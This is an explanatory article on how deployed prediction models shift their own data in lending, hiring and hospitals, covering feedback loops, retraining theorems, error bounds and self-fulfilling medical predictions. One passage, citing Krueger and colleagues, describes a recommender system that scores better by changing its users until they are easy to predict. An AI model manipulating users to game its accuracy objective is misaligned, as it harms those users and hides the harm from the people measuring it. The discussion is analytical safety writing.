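# When a deployed machine learning model changes its own data: the risks of not expecting it in lending, hiring and similar decisions

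## How a deployed model changes its own data

Model-caused shift is a change in a machine learning model's data caused by the model's own use. Banks, employers, hospitals and schools train models on records of past cases and use the predictions to decide new ones. Those decisions affect how people behave, what happens to them and which facts about them are recorded, so eventually the model works on data unlike its training data. Researchers also call such a shift induced, endogenous or performative. Performative prediction, a branch of machine learning theory dating from 2020, studies predictions that influence what they predict.

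A lender, for example, has records of past borrowers. Each record contains features (income, debt, savings) and an outcome (the borrower repaid or defaulted). In training, an algorithm searches for the rule, called the model, that predicts the most outcomes correctly from the features alone. The lender then applies the model to new applicants, whose outcomes nobody knows yet.

This works as long as the new applicants come from the same distribution as the old ones. A distribution is how often each combination of features and outcomes occurs in a population. The source distribution is the one that produced the training records, before the model was in use. Standard theory assumes that new cases come from the source distribution too. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain in *Performative Prediction* (2023) that this theory treats the process that generates the data as fixed and unaffected by any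 model's predictions.

### Covariate, target and concept shift

In covariate shift, the mix of features, P(X), changes, while the chance of each outcome given the features, P(Y|X), stays the same. For example, a lender opens a branch near a university and gets many more applicants with short credit histories, but people with any given history repay as often as before. In target shift, the mix of outcomes, P(Y), changes, while the mix of features for each outcome, P(X|Y), stays the same. The share of applicants who would default might rise from 5 to 10 percent, while the mix of features among defaulters stays the same, as does the mix among repayers. *Model Transferability with Responsive Decision Subjects* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2023) uses these two definitions. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) uses "concept shift" to mean a change in the relationship between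 features and outcomes. Applicants might default more often than last year's applicants with the same income, debt and savings, perhaps because rents have gone up.

None of these definitions includes the cause of the shift. Outside shift is a change that would have happened without the model, such as a recession. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) gives the example of a crash predictor trained on summer data and then used on snowy roads. This is outside shift because the model does not affect the snowfall. A system that warns drivers of imminent collisions does change its own data, because if it works, drivers brake and the crashes it predicts do not happen.

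A model can cause all three kinds of shift. Applicants who pay down their credit cards because a score rewards it produce covariate shift, at least if their chance of repaying changes to match. A higher interest rate that pushes borrowers into default produces concept shift. Chen and colleagues describe target shift with a model of imitation from evolutionary game theory, in which people copy whichever group the classifier labels correctly more often. If half of all applicants are creditworthy, and the classifier labels 90 percent of them correctly but only 70 percent of the rest, its overall accuracy is 80 percent and the creditworthy share in the next round becomes 0.5 × 0.9 / 0.8, or about 56 percent.

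The cause matters because of what a lender can do about it. Under outside shift the new distribution is the same whichever model the lender picks, so the lender can collect fresh data and compare candidates on them. Under model-caused shift every candidate h comes with its own distribution, which theorists write D(h). The quantity to worry about is then the induced risk, the expected error of a model on the distribution that its own deployment produces:

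$$\text{Err}_{D(h)}(h) = P_{D(h)}\big(h(X) \neq Y\big)$$

The model appears twice in this expression. Any adjustment to h alters the predictions and also the people about whom it makes them.

### Four routes in lending and hiring

*A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) reviews 27 papers and sorts the feedback loops in them by which stage of the decision process a decision feeds back into. It names five types: individual, feature, outcome, ML model and sampling loops. In lending and hiring these amount to four routes, since individual and feature loops both affect how applicants appear in the model's inputs.

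The first route is that people alter their features, which is usually called strategic response when they do it to get a better decision. Pagan and colleagues distinguish the individual loop, in which the person really changes, from the feature loop, in which only the feature does. A student who learns more mathematics because a college asks for it has really changed, while one who only drills for the entrance test has changed a feature. So has a loan applicant who opens several credit lines to improve a credit file without becoming better able to repay. The two loops are hard to tell apart in practice, and Pagan and colleagues remark that many theoretical papers also blur them. Features can also change without strategy, as when a borrower's credit score rises after repayment or falls after default.

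A decision can also alter the outcome, and the standard example is loan pricing. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) describes a bank that charges more interest to customers whose predicted risk of default is high. The higher interest makes their payments harder to meet, so more of them default than the model predicted. Kehrenberg and colleagues think a bank could perhaps fix this by predicting default at a stated interest rate, but they consider strategic response a harder problem because it breaks the correlations that the model learned from historical data. Something similar can happen after hiring if an employer gives less training to recruits with low predicted potential.

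A decision can also hide outcomes. A lender learns whether a borrower repays only if it grants the loan, and an employer learns how well a candidate works only if it hires the candidate. Statisticians call such records selective labels. The population may stay the same while the data about it change. Suppose a model wrongly rates florists as bad risks. No florist gets a loan, so the lender never records the repayments that would correct the mistake. If the model makes the opposite mistake and approves people who default, the lender finds out within months. Pagan and colleagues call this the ML model loop, because the model's decisions determine which outcomes enter the next round of training data.

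Last, a model can change who applies. Pagan and colleagues describe an admissions process in which a group with low acceptance rates becomes discouraged and sends fewer applications the following year. Their other example is speech recognition that works badly for non-native speakers, who stop using it. The company then collects recordings mostly from native speakers and trains the next version on them. This sampling loop can be hard to notice because the people who leave no longer appear in the data.

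A single lending model can set off all of these feedback loops at once. Pagan and colleagues connect each loop to a type of bias. Sampling and ML model loops can leave groups out of the data. Feature and outcome loops can make the recorded measures describe people less accurately. Individual loops can cause earlier unfair decisions to affect people's real circumstances, and better measurement will not remove those effects. They found that loops can reduce biases as well as reinforce them.

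### Savings, debt and 100 points

Chen and colleagues illustrate strategic response with a loan score that multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results. The weights are +2 for income, +3 for education, +5 for savings and −10 for debt. One applicant knows these weights, has $20,000 in savings and owes $40,000.

With money counted in thousands of dollars, savings contribute 5 × 20 = 100 points and debt contributes −10 × 40 = −400, for a combined −300. The applicant then uses all the savings to pay off half the debt. Savings now contribute nothing and debt contributes −200, so the score has gone up by 100 points, while income, education and net worth (minus $20,000) have not changed.

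The applicant will pay less interest, which helps, but no longer has any reserve for a lost job or a broken car. The training records cannot show whether the applicant has become a safer borrower, because the people in them who had $20,000 of debt and no savings did not get there by rearranging their money for this score.

Theorists have handled the question by assumption. In classic work on strategic classification, the theory of people who adapt to a classifier, they assume that the applicant's true chance of repaying does not change. People who move into the profile "some debt, no savings" then keep their old level of risk, so the relationship between features and repayment changes, which is called concept shift. Chen and colleagues instead assume that the applicant takes on the repayment chance of others with the new profile, which is covariate shift, and they derive bounds on the error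 that such responses can add. The lender should discount the new profile if the first assumption holds and be glad that applicants are paying off debt if the second does, but it cannot tell from the application form which is true.

### What being unaware consists of

Careful people can miss a data shift caused by the model just by following the usual working habits, each of which is sensible when the data are fixed.

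Before launch, a team sets aside some of its historical records and measures the model's error on them. Those records come from the source distribution, so the test estimates how the model would do on people who have never had to deal with it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner make the gap precise. Let φ be the model now in use and θ its proposed replacement. Then

$$\text{Risk}(\theta, D(\theta)) = \text{Risk}(\theta, D(\phi)) + \big[\text{Risk}(\theta, D(\theta)) - \text{Risk}(\theta, D(\phi))\big]$$

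The first term on the right is the new model's error under present conditions, which a test on recent records estimates well. The bracket is the change in error due to the data shift that deploying θ causes. Existing records generally lack the information needed to estimate this change. For a first model there is no φ, so the source distribution replaces D(φ).

After launch, the team monitors the data and attributes any change to outside causes. This mistake is easy to make because, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner note, a model's influence shows up in practice as ordinary distribution shift. If defaults rise in the year after a lender starts setting interest rates by predicted risk, the monthly figures look much the same whether a weak economy or the new pricing caused the rise. A lender that blames the economy may well raise its rates again.

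The third habit is to retrain on the latest data whenever performance slips. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that the retrained model causes a new shift in the data, so the problem soon returns, and meanwhile a model that is no longer the best one stays in use. Suppose, for example, that 5 percent of a group of borrowers would default without any extra charge for risk, and that each percentage point of predicted risk raises interest enough to add half a point to the actual default rate. A model trained on old records predicts 5 percent, the lender sets interest rates accordingly, and 7.5 percent default. Retraining moves the prediction to 7.5 percent, the lender raises interest rates, and 8.75 percent default. The next two rounds give default rates of about 9.4 and 9.7 percent, approaching 10 percent.

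At 10 percent, the prediction matches the outcome. Theorists would call this model stable, because retraining it on the data it has produced would leave it unchanged. It looks excellent on every report, yet half of the defaults it correctly predicts happen only because of the price the lender set based on the prediction. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare such stable points to echo chambers, since the data collected there never contradict the model.

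### Why this is a safety problem

Distribution shift can hurt people whatever its cause. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety*, cite malfunctions in self-driving systems and errors in clinical ones. In such cases, a wrong output causes the harm, and someone can find it by comparing outputs with what happened. A shift caused by the model itself can do harm even when the outputs match what happened.

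Fybish and Susnjak, who reviewed 84 works, use a hospital model that predicts death as their running example. The model gives a patient a high chance of dying, the doctors switch from life-saving treatment to comfort care, and the patient dies. The prediction is recorded as correct, even if treatment would have saved the patient. It is a self-fulfilling prediction because acting on it makes the predicted outcome more likely. Accuracy figures rise, staff trust the model more, and retraining on the new deaths leads it to overestimate the risk for similar patients. The example is an illustration and doesn't show how often such deaths occur, but the problem can arise whenever a model's predictions influence decisions that affect survival and the team scores the model on the resulting outcomes.

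Self-defeating predictions, which become less likely to come true when people act on them, carry a less obvious danger. Suppose a hospital predicts which patients will soon be readmitted and gives them extra follow-up care, and many of them stay well. If the hospital retrains the model on these results, the model will rate similar patients as low risk, and they may not get the follow-up care that kept the earlier patients out of hospital.

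Krueger and colleagues add the concern that training can reward a model for changing its users. A recommendation system judged by the accuracy of its predictions can score better by predicting its users better or by changing who they are until they are easy to predict, and the accuracy figure does not show which happened. Similarly, a lender's error rate can fall because applicants with unusual finances have given up applying, and the error rate alone would not show this.

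Model-caused shift is not bad in itself. The collision warning is meant to prevent the collisions it predicts, and Kehrenberg and colleagues describe American school districts that predict which students may not graduate so that staff can help them. Krueger and colleagues see the danger in unexpected shifts. Designers who expect an effect can decide whether they want it and arrange to measure it. Otherwise, applicants and patients suffer the consequences of an effect that nobody chose.

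### Earlier forms of the warning

Economists faced this problem first. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner trace it to Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that an authoritative economic forecast would change the economy and so invalidate itself. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, answered that a correct public forecast can still exist. If the outcome changes continuously with the forecast, some forecast equals the outcome it causes, as the 10 percent forecast did for the borrowers above.

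Charles Goodhart, a British economist, observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once the authorities use it for control. The popular version of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. The savings-and-debt applicant fits this law well. Kehrenberg and colleagues caution that model-caused shift is broader than Goodhart's law, because it does not require anyone to manipulate a measure. For example, drivers who follow a forecast of the fastest route congest it without trying to fool the forecaster.

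Robert Lucas made a related argument in 1976 against the large statistical models of the economy that governments used to compare policies. People make decisions in light of the current policy, so a model fitted under one policy describes behaviour that the next policy will change. In his notation, the parameters of behaviour are a function of the policy, much as D(h) is a function of the model. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) describes its prediction problem as central to the Lucas critique.

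Machine learning developed largely without this history, and the warning returned in work on software maintenance. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), by Sculley, Holt and other Google engineers, warned that live systems often end up influencing their own behaviour if they update over time, which makes it difficult to predict what a model will do before its release. The paper distinguishes direct loops, in which a model influences the selection of its own future training data, from hidden loops, in which two systems affect each other through the outside world. Its example of a hidden loop is two stock-trading models at rival firms. Two lenders would be in the same position if each one's model used credit files that the other's decisions affect. The paper adds that loops are hardest to detect when they work gradually, as they may when a company seldom updates its model.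 For direct loops, it suggests using some randomisation or keeping part of the data free of the model's influence.

Sculley and colleagues focused on the burden on engineers, whereas Chen and colleagues, in 2023, wrote about the people subject to decisions. One aim of their paper was to raise awareness of the shift in "high-stake scenarios". They warned that being unaware of it might lead to unintended consequences. They described their contribution as mostly theoretical, tested it on synthetic responses, and named experiments with real people as the natural next step.

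## Theory: how much error an unforeseen response can cause

Theorists of performative prediction assume that people respond to a model in a certain way, then calculate how that response changes the model's error. Their results show what can go wrong and how large the damage can be, but not how strongly real borrowers or patients respond.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, supplied the definitions that most later work uses. A model has parameters θ, which are the numbers that training adjusts, and deploying the model produces the distribution D(θ). A loss function ℓ gives each prediction a penalty that depends on how far it is from the outcome. The induced risk is the average penalty on the distribution that the model itself produces:

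$$\text{PR}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta)}\,[\ell(z;\theta)]$$

Here z stands for one person's features and outcome. If the loss is 1 for a wrong decision and 0 for a correct one, the induced risk is the share of wrong decisions.

The optimal model has the lowest induced risk, whereas a stable model only has to be the best for the data it has already produced. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that in general neither property implies the other. Stability is also easier to check. A lender can collect data under the current model, retrain, and see whether the model changes. To test for optimality, it would have to know how every other model would perform on the distribution that model would produce.

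### A forecast that raises defaults

Suppose a lender makes one forecast f of the share of its borrowers who will default, and charges all of them more interest the higher the forecast is. Without this charge, 20 percent default. The charge adds a quarter of the forecast, so the default rate is

$$p(f) = 0.20 + 0.25f$$

The lender measures its error as (y − f)² for each borrower, where y is 1 for a default and 0 for repayment. The average over all borrowers is

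$$p(1-p) + (p-f)^2$$

The term p(1 − p) arises because some borrowers default and others repay. It is largest when half the borrowers default, and it remains even if the forecast equals the default rate. The term (p − f)² is the error added when the forecast differs from the default rate.

A lender unaware of its own influence finds a 20 percent default rate in its old records and forecasts 20 percent. On those records the error is 0.16. After launch, 25 percent of borrowers default, and the error rises to 0.1875 + 0.0025 = 0.19. The response adds 0.03 to the error, but retraining can remove only 0.0025 of this, the part that arises because the forecast is now too low. The rest arises because outcomes have become more mixed and therefore harder to predict.

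| Forecast | Default rate after launch | Error on existing records before launch | Error after launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (trained on old records) | 25% | 0.160 | 0.190 |
| 25% (first retraining) | 26.25% | 0.188 | 0.194 |
| 26.25% (second retraining) | 26.6% | 0.194 | 0.195 |
| 26.7% (stable model) | 26.7% | 0.196 | 0.196 |
| 15% (optimal model) | 23.75% | 0.163 | 0.189 |

Each retraining looks like an improvement before launch. When 25 percent of borrowers default, a forecast of 25 percent has an error of 0.188 on the latest records, slightly better than the 0.190 of the forecast in use. Once the lender launches the new forecast, it raises interest again and the error is 0.194. The process ends at 26.7 percent, where the forecast exactly matches the default rate, but both the default rate and the error are then higher than at any earlier step.

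Substituting the formula for p into the average error gives 0.20 − 0.15f + 0.5f², which is lowest at f = 0.15. This forecast of 15 percent is far too low, since 23.75 percent of borrowers then default. But the cheaper loans keep more people solvent, and the outcomes become less mixed, which reduces the average error by more than the inaccurate forecast adds to it. An ordinary test would reject this forecast, because its error on the old records is 0.163, compared with 0.160 for the 20 percent forecast. To find it, the lender would have to know that the default rate rises by a quarter of the forecast. Some algorithms search for the optimal model by first estimating this response.

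"Optimal" here means only that the prediction error is as low as possible. A lender that set its interest rates for a default rate of 15 percent might well lose money if the actual rate was 23.75 percent.

### When retraining settles down

In this example each retraining moves the forecast a quarter as far as the one before, so the forecasts settle down. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining always converges to a single stable model if

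$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}$$

The sensitivity ε measures how strongly the data respond to the model. When the model's parameters change by some amount, the distribution of the data changes by at most ε times that amount. Perdomo and colleagues measure the change in the distribution by the earth mover's distance. If each distribution is a heap of soil, this distance is the least work needed to reshape one heap into the other, where work is the amount of soil moved times how far it travels. For two default rates, the distance is the difference between them, so ε is 0.25 in the lending example.

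The smoothness β limits how fast the slope of the loss function can change when the data or the parameters change. The strong convexity γ is the loss function's minimum curvature, which determines how sharply the loss must rise on either side of the best parameters. For squared error, the slope with respect to the forecast f is 2(f − y), where y is the outcome. This slope changes by 2 for each unit of change in f or y, so β and γ are both 2 and the limit on ε is 1.

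The proof compares two models a distance d apart. Their data differ by at most εd, so the slopes of their average losses differ by at most βεd at any point. Since each slope must rise by at least γ per unit of distance, the two retrained models are at most (εβ/γ)d apart. If εβ/γ is below 1, retraining brings any two models closer together, and repeating it leads every starting model to the same place. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner write the result for k rounds of retraining as

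$$\|\theta_k - \theta_{\text{PS}}\| \le \left(\frac{\varepsilon\beta}{\gamma}\right)^k \|\theta_0 - \theta_{\text{PS}}\|$$

where θ₀ is the first model and θ with the subscript PS is the stable one. The lending forecast starts 6.7 percentage points below the stable value. One retraining reduces the gap to 1.7 points and another to 0.4.

Perdomo and colleagues also showed that retraining can fail if any one of the three assumptions does not hold. In a version of one of their examples, a hospital gives extra care to a group of patients whenever it forecasts a readmission rate of 50 percent or more. The care prevents every readmission, and without it every patient is readmitted. A forecast of 100 percent therefore leads to no readmissions, so the retrained forecast is 0. That forecast leads to every patient being readmitted, and retraining keeps alternating between the two. No stable model exists,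 because the response jumps at 50 percent and no finite ε can describe it. In another of their examples, the loss function is a straight line, so it has no curvature, and retraining swings between the two most extreme models however small ε is.

*Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) proved that retraining on data from several earlier rounds converges for a broader class of problems than retraining on only the latest round. Suppose the readmission rate is 90 percent minus 1.2 times the forecast, so ε is 1.2, which is over the limit. Starting from a forecast of 50 percent, ordinary retraining gives 30, 54, 25 and 60 percent, with growing swings. If the hospital instead trains on the last two rounds of data in equal parts, the forecasts after 50 and 30 are 42, 47, 37, 40 and 44 percent, and they settle at about 41.

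### Why a stable model can still be a bad one

Convergence would be reassuring if stable models were always close to optimal ones. Perdomo and colleagues proved that the distance between them is at most

$$\frac{2L\varepsilon}{\gamma}$$

where L is the most that the loss can change per unit of change in the data. In the lending example L is 1, so the stable and optimal forecasts can be at most 25 percentage points apart. They are in fact about 12 points apart. For a lender, a guarantee of 25 points is not worth much.

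Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, found that there may be no useful guarantee. They constructed problems in which retraining converges to the model with the highest induced risk. This can happen when ε is between γ/2β and the limit, γ/β.

A stronger effect of interest on defaults is enough to make retraining converge to the forecast with the highest error. If the default rate is 12.5 percent plus three quarters of the forecast, so that ε is 0.75, retraining converges to a forecast of 50 percent. Half the borrowers then default, as the lender predicted, and the squared error is 0.25, the highest of any forecast. With a forecast of 0, only 12.5 percent of borrowers would default and the error would be 0.125.

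A forecast of 100 percent also has an error of 0.125. It raises interest so much that 87.5 percent of the borrowers default, which makes their outcomes as easy to predict as when 87.5 percent repay. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering, as opposed to learning from the present data. A lender that looked only at induced risk would have no reason to prefer the low-interest loans to the high-interest ones. So even a lender that expects a response and searches for the optimal model needs to watch the default rate as well as the error.

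Miller and colleagues also proved that, under a further condition on how the distribution responds, the induced risk curve has a single valley if ε is at most γ/2β. The original lending example has such a curve, with its lowest point at 15 percent. In the stronger version, the curve has a peak instead, and retraining leads to that peak, where the induced risk is highest.

### What a lender could know before launch

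Retraining theory follows a long sequence of models, but a lender about to launch its first one more immediately needs to know how much worse a model trained on old records might be than the best model it could launch. Chen and colleagues derived bounds on this excess error, which is the induced risk of the model that fits the source distribution best, minus the lowest induced risk any model could have.

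For covariate shift, in which the mix of features changes but the chance of repayment for given features does not, they use importance weights. The weight of a feature value is how common it is after deployment divided by how common it was before. If twice as many applicants have a certain score after the launch, that score has a weight of 2. The bound is

$$\text{excess error} \le \sqrt{\text{Err}}\,\left(\sigma_S + \sigma_T\right)$$

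Err is the error of the optimal model on the source distribution. The two σs are the standard deviations of the weights for the distributions that the source-trained model and the optimal model each produce. The bound is therefore large if either model would cause many people to change, or if the optimal model fits the old records badly.

To get a number out of this, Chen and colleagues assume a simple kind of strategic response. Applicants have scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the lender approves everyone above a threshold. Only applicants within a distance B below the threshold try to raise their scores, and the closer they are, the more likely they are to succeed. Under these assumptions they state the bound

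$$\text{excess error} \le \sqrt{\frac{2B}{3}\,\text{Err}}$$

With B = 0.15 and Err = 0.1, this is 0.10, or up to ten additional wrong decisions per hundred applicants.

The figure of 0.10 appears to be too low by a factor of two. The weights have a variance of 2B/3 by the paper's own calculation, so σ_S and σ_T are each √(2B/3), and the general bound adds them, which gives 0.20. The excess error may still never exceed 0.10 in this setting, but the published proof does not establish that.

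Counting the applicants who raise their scores gives a tighter limit on the excess error than 0.20. With B = 0.15, 15 percent of applicants try to raise their scores and half of them succeed, which is 7.5 percent of all applicants. This can change any model's error by at most 0.075. In the worst case, the source-trained model's error rises by 0.075 and the optimal model's error falls by 0.075, for a total of 0.15. The corrected bound is tighter than this only if the optimal model would make errors on fewer than about 6 percent of the old records. Both are upper limits, and the real excess could be close to zero.

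Chen and colleagues also proved that some error is unavoidable. Their result for target shift, in which the share of good outcomes changes but the mix of features for each outcome does not, is that any model must have an error of at least

$$\frac{|p - p(h)|\,\big(1 - |\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}|\big)}{2}$$

on either the source distribution or the one it produces. Here p is the share of good outcomes before deployment and p(h) the share afterwards. TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of good borrowers the model approves, and FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of bad borrowers it approves. If the share of good outcomes changes by 0.1 and the two rates are 0.5 apart, the error must be at least 0.1 × 0.5 / 2 = 0.025 on one distribution or the other.

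This floor can be far below the actual error. A model that approves 75 percent of good borrowers and 25 percent of bad ones has approval rates 0.5 apart, and it misclassifies a quarter of all applicants, which is ten times the floor. That error is the same whatever the share of good borrowers, so the shift adds none. With other approval rates, the shift can reduce the error. A model that approves 90 percent of good borrowers and 40 percent of bad ones misclassifies 25 percent of applicants when half are good, and 22 percent when the share of good borrowers rises to 60 percent.

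Chen and colleagues say of another of their lower bounds that the lender can compute it without deploying the model, since it contains nothing that depends on the induced distribution. The formula does not bear this out:

$$\frac{d_{\text{TV}}\big(D_{Y|S},\,D_Y(h)\big) - d_{\text{TV}}\big(D_{X|S},\,D_X(h)\big)}{2}$$

Here d_TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. D_Y(h) and D_X(h) are the mixes of outcomes and features after deployment, which the lender does not know in advance. Even if the lender knew them, the bound would be useless under covariate shift. When the chance of repayment for given features stays the same, the mix of outcomes cannot change more than the mix of features, so the bound is never above zero.

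Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a lender generally cannot compute the induced distribution before deployment. They suggest that the lender assume a particular response, or consider several plausible ones and take the worst result. This is a sensible use of the bounds, but it helps only a lender that already expects a response and has some idea of what it will be.

### Good predictions and harmed patients

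The lending model becomes both accurate and harmful after several rounds of retraining. In medicine, a model can become both after a single deployment, as van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) proved in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*.

By "accurate" they mean that the model ranks patients well, which they measure with the AUC (area under the curve), a standard score in medical research. For a model that predicts survival, the AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen survivor has a higher prediction than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

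In one example, a hospital gives radiotherapy to everyone with end-stage cancer but wants to spare some patients the side effects. It builds a model that predicts patients' six-month survival from how fast their tumours grow, and continues treating only those with the better predicted survival, whose tumours grow slowly. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation, so the hospital now withholds treatment from the patients who would benefit most.

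In an invented example, half the patients have slow tumours, and 60 percent of them survive six months with or without radiotherapy. The other half have fast tumours, and 40 percent of them survive with radiotherapy and 20 percent without it. The AUC rises from 0.60 before the launch to 0.71 afterwards, because patients with fast tumours, who had the worse predictions, no longer receive radiotherapy and die more often. A team that monitored only the AUC would report an improvement, although survival among patients with fast tumours had halved.

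The proof works through every possible case for two groups of patients and a hospital that previously treated either everyone or no one. When the hospital starts treating only one of the groups, treatment changes for just one of them, and so only that group's outcomes can change. If this widens the gap between the groups, the AUC rises, and if it narrows the gap, the AUC falls. Withholding an effective treatment from the group with the worse outlook always widens the gap. So does giving an effective treatment to the group with the better outlook when no one had it before, and that helps patients. A rising AUC can therefore mean benefit or harm, depending on what the hospital did before:

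| Whom the hospital treats under the model | Whom it treated before | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a good predicted outcome | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients with a good predicted outcome | No one | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at high predicted risk | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at high predicted risk | No one | Harm | Benefit |

The conditions for harm do not include the model's performance on historical data, so a model can do very well in validation studies, including studies at other hospitals, and still make patients worse off when doctors act on it. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also calculated the outcomes for a range of ordinary treatment effects. Without extreme assumptions, they found harmful models whose AUC stayed stable or rose, in some cases by more than 0.1.

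A hospital can also make the opposite mistake and withdraw a model that saves lives. Suppose the hospital used to treat no one, then begins treating the patients the model rates as high-risk, and the treatment works. The gap in outcomes between high-risk and low-risk patients narrows, so the AUC falls and the model appears to perform poorly.

Another warning sign is a loss of calibration. A model is calibrated if, for example, 40 percent of patients survive among those it gives a 40 percent chance of survival. In the radiotherapy example, it gives patients with fast tumours a 40 percent chance and only 20 percent survive, so a calibration check would show that something had changed. Van Amsterdam and colleagues proved that, in their setting, a model can be calibrated both on the historical data and after deployment only if it changed no one's treatment, or changed it only where treatment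 makes no difference, so a model that stays calibrated without being updated has had no effect on outcomes. A loss of calibration does not show whether the effect was good or bad.

Retraining removes this warning. The lender's stable forecast of 26.7 percent exactly matches the default rate among current borrowers. It is too high for earlier borrowers, most of all for those from before the first launch, 20 percent of whom defaulted. But a lender that discards its old records after each retraining cannot make this comparison.

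### When a trial run confirms the forecasts

Many organisations try a model on a small group before using it on everyone, but the people in the trial may respond differently from everyone else. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) studies how far results from a sample still hold for the population when the sample, the population or both react to the predictions.

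In the worst case, people in the sample respond in ways that make the predictions come true, but the wider population responds in ways that make them wrong. Suppose a lender forecasts that 10 percent of borrowers will default, sets low interest rates to match, and tries this in one region. Borrowers there find the payments easy to meet and 10 percent default, so the mean squared error is 0.09. When the lender offers the same loans across the country, other borrowers use the low rates to borrow more than they can afford. Thirty percent of them default, raising the error to 0.25. Retraining on data from the trial region would not have helped, because those data matched the forecast.

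Rodemann and colleagues assume only a limit on how far the distribution can move, not any particular response. They estimate this limit from the share of people in the sample whose data change after the predictions. Within that limit, they take the most favourable distribution for the sample and the least favourable one for the population. The trial could understate the model's error by at most the difference in error between these two distributions.

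The resulting bounds grow with the share of people who respond. In ordinary statistics, a large enough sample nearly eliminates the gap between sample and population. Here, for a given number of retrainings, the bound on excess error shrinks to zero only if the share of people who respond does too. If the response is strong enough, repeatedly retraining on the same group can make the bound grow exponentially. Rodemann and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between changing the world and learning from it. A job centre that uses predictions to send more people to training courses may help more of them, but it will know less about how well its model would work on new clients.

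Rodemann and colleagues illustrate the bound with German employment records. Of 60,147 people who lost their jobs in 2012, 1,816 had a change in at least one recorded feature within 14 days. With 95 percent confidence, the error on the wider population exceeds the error on this sample by no more than about 0.3. Sampling accounts for only 0.01 of that, and the 3 percent of people whose data changed account for the other 0.29. Error here is measured by logistic loss. Forecasting 50 percent for everybody gives a loss of 0.69, so 0.3 is a very large allowance. The records contain no past predictions, and they present the calculation only as an illustration. It also covers only the case in which the sample responds and the rest of the population does not.

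Rodemann and colleagues recommend, against common habit, using the original model on the wider population and the data from later retrainings to judge how far its results might shift. Of all the models in a sequence of retrainings, the first has the tightest guarantee for new people, because it learned from data that no prediction had yet affected. The later rounds help estimate how many people respond. However, the model with the tightest guarantee does not necessarily have the lowest error, and outside shift may make an old model less accurate in the meantime.

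### What the results assume

Most of the retraining theory assumes that the same model always leads to the same distribution, whenever it is launched. But earlier models can have lasting effects on real borrowers, since a default caused by last year's interest rate stays on the credit file for years. Rodemann and colleagues use a more general framework in which the next distribution depends on the present one as well as on the model. Neither framework includes shifts with outside causes, so the theorems don't cover a recession halfway through a sequence of retrainings.

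The convergence theorem also requires the data distribution to change smoothly with the model. When a lender approves everyone above a cut-off and rejects everyone below it, a tiny change in the model can reverse the decision for some applicants and change what happens to them. If many applicants have scores near the cut-off, a small adjustment may shift the distribution sharply. The theorem also assumes the lender has unlimited data. Perdomo and colleagues prove a version for finite samples, in which retraining gets close to the stable model with high probability, but the number of records required in each round grows exponentially with the number of features.

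Requiring strong convexity in the parameters excludes most neural networks. Two networks with very different parameters can give every applicant the same prediction, and applicants respond to the prediction. Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel (2023), in *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks*, therefore let the data distribution depend on the model's predictions instead of its parameters. According to Rodemann and colleagues, this removes the need for convexity in the parameters but requires stronger assumptions about how people respond. They add that developers can check whether their chosen loss function and type of model meet the conditions, but can only estimate the response.

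Chen and colleagues' bound for strategic response assumes covariate shift, so it holds only if applicants who reach a higher score become as likely to repay as others with that score. It does not apply if their true risk stays the same. The medical proof by van Amsterdam and colleagues assumes a single feature with two values, a past policy of treating everyone or no one, and a mix of patients that the model does not alter. They leave richer features and varied past treatment for later work, and most hospitals would need that work before they could rely on the table of benefits and harms.

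Finally, a lender would need to know ε to apply the convergence theorem, and it cannot estimate ε from its existing records. It would have to launch at least two models and compare the default rates that followed. In the lending example, forecasts of 20 and 25 percent lead to default rates of 25 and 26.25 percent. Dividing the difference in default rates by the difference in forecasts gives an ε of 0.25. If rents had risen between the two launches and added 2.5 percentage points to the second default rate, the same calculation would give 0.75, and the lender would conclude that its forecasts affect defaults three times as strongly as they do.

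## Simulations: decisions repeated over time

A simulation follows one invented population through time, whereas a theorem covers every population that meets its assumptions. Researchers specify who the applicants are, how the lender decides and how each decision changes the applicants, and a computer repeats the cycle for as many rounds as they want. This can show that a mechanism is enough to cause a harm and how long the harm takes to build up, but not that real people respond as the researchers assumed. The results therefore depend heavily on the rule that turns a decision into a change in someone's circumstances, and researchers have chosen very different rules.

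### Loans that lower credit scores

The best-known result in this field needs only one round. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, asked what a loan does to the credit score of the person who receives it. In their simulation, repayment adds 75 points and default removes 150. For a borrower who repays with probability p, the expected change is

$$75p - 150(1-p) = 225p - 150$$

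which is zero when p is two thirds. A loan to someone with a 60 percent chance of repaying lowers that person's score by 15 points on average, and a loan to someone with an 80 percent chance raises it by 30.

A lender that cares only about profit avoids the harmful loans without trying to. If a default costs it four times what it earns on a repaid loan, it breaks even at an 80 percent chance of repayment, so every loan it willingly makes also raises the borrower's expected score. Liu and colleagues proved that profit-only lending never lowers a group's average score if the lender needs a higher chance of repayment to break even than the borrower does.

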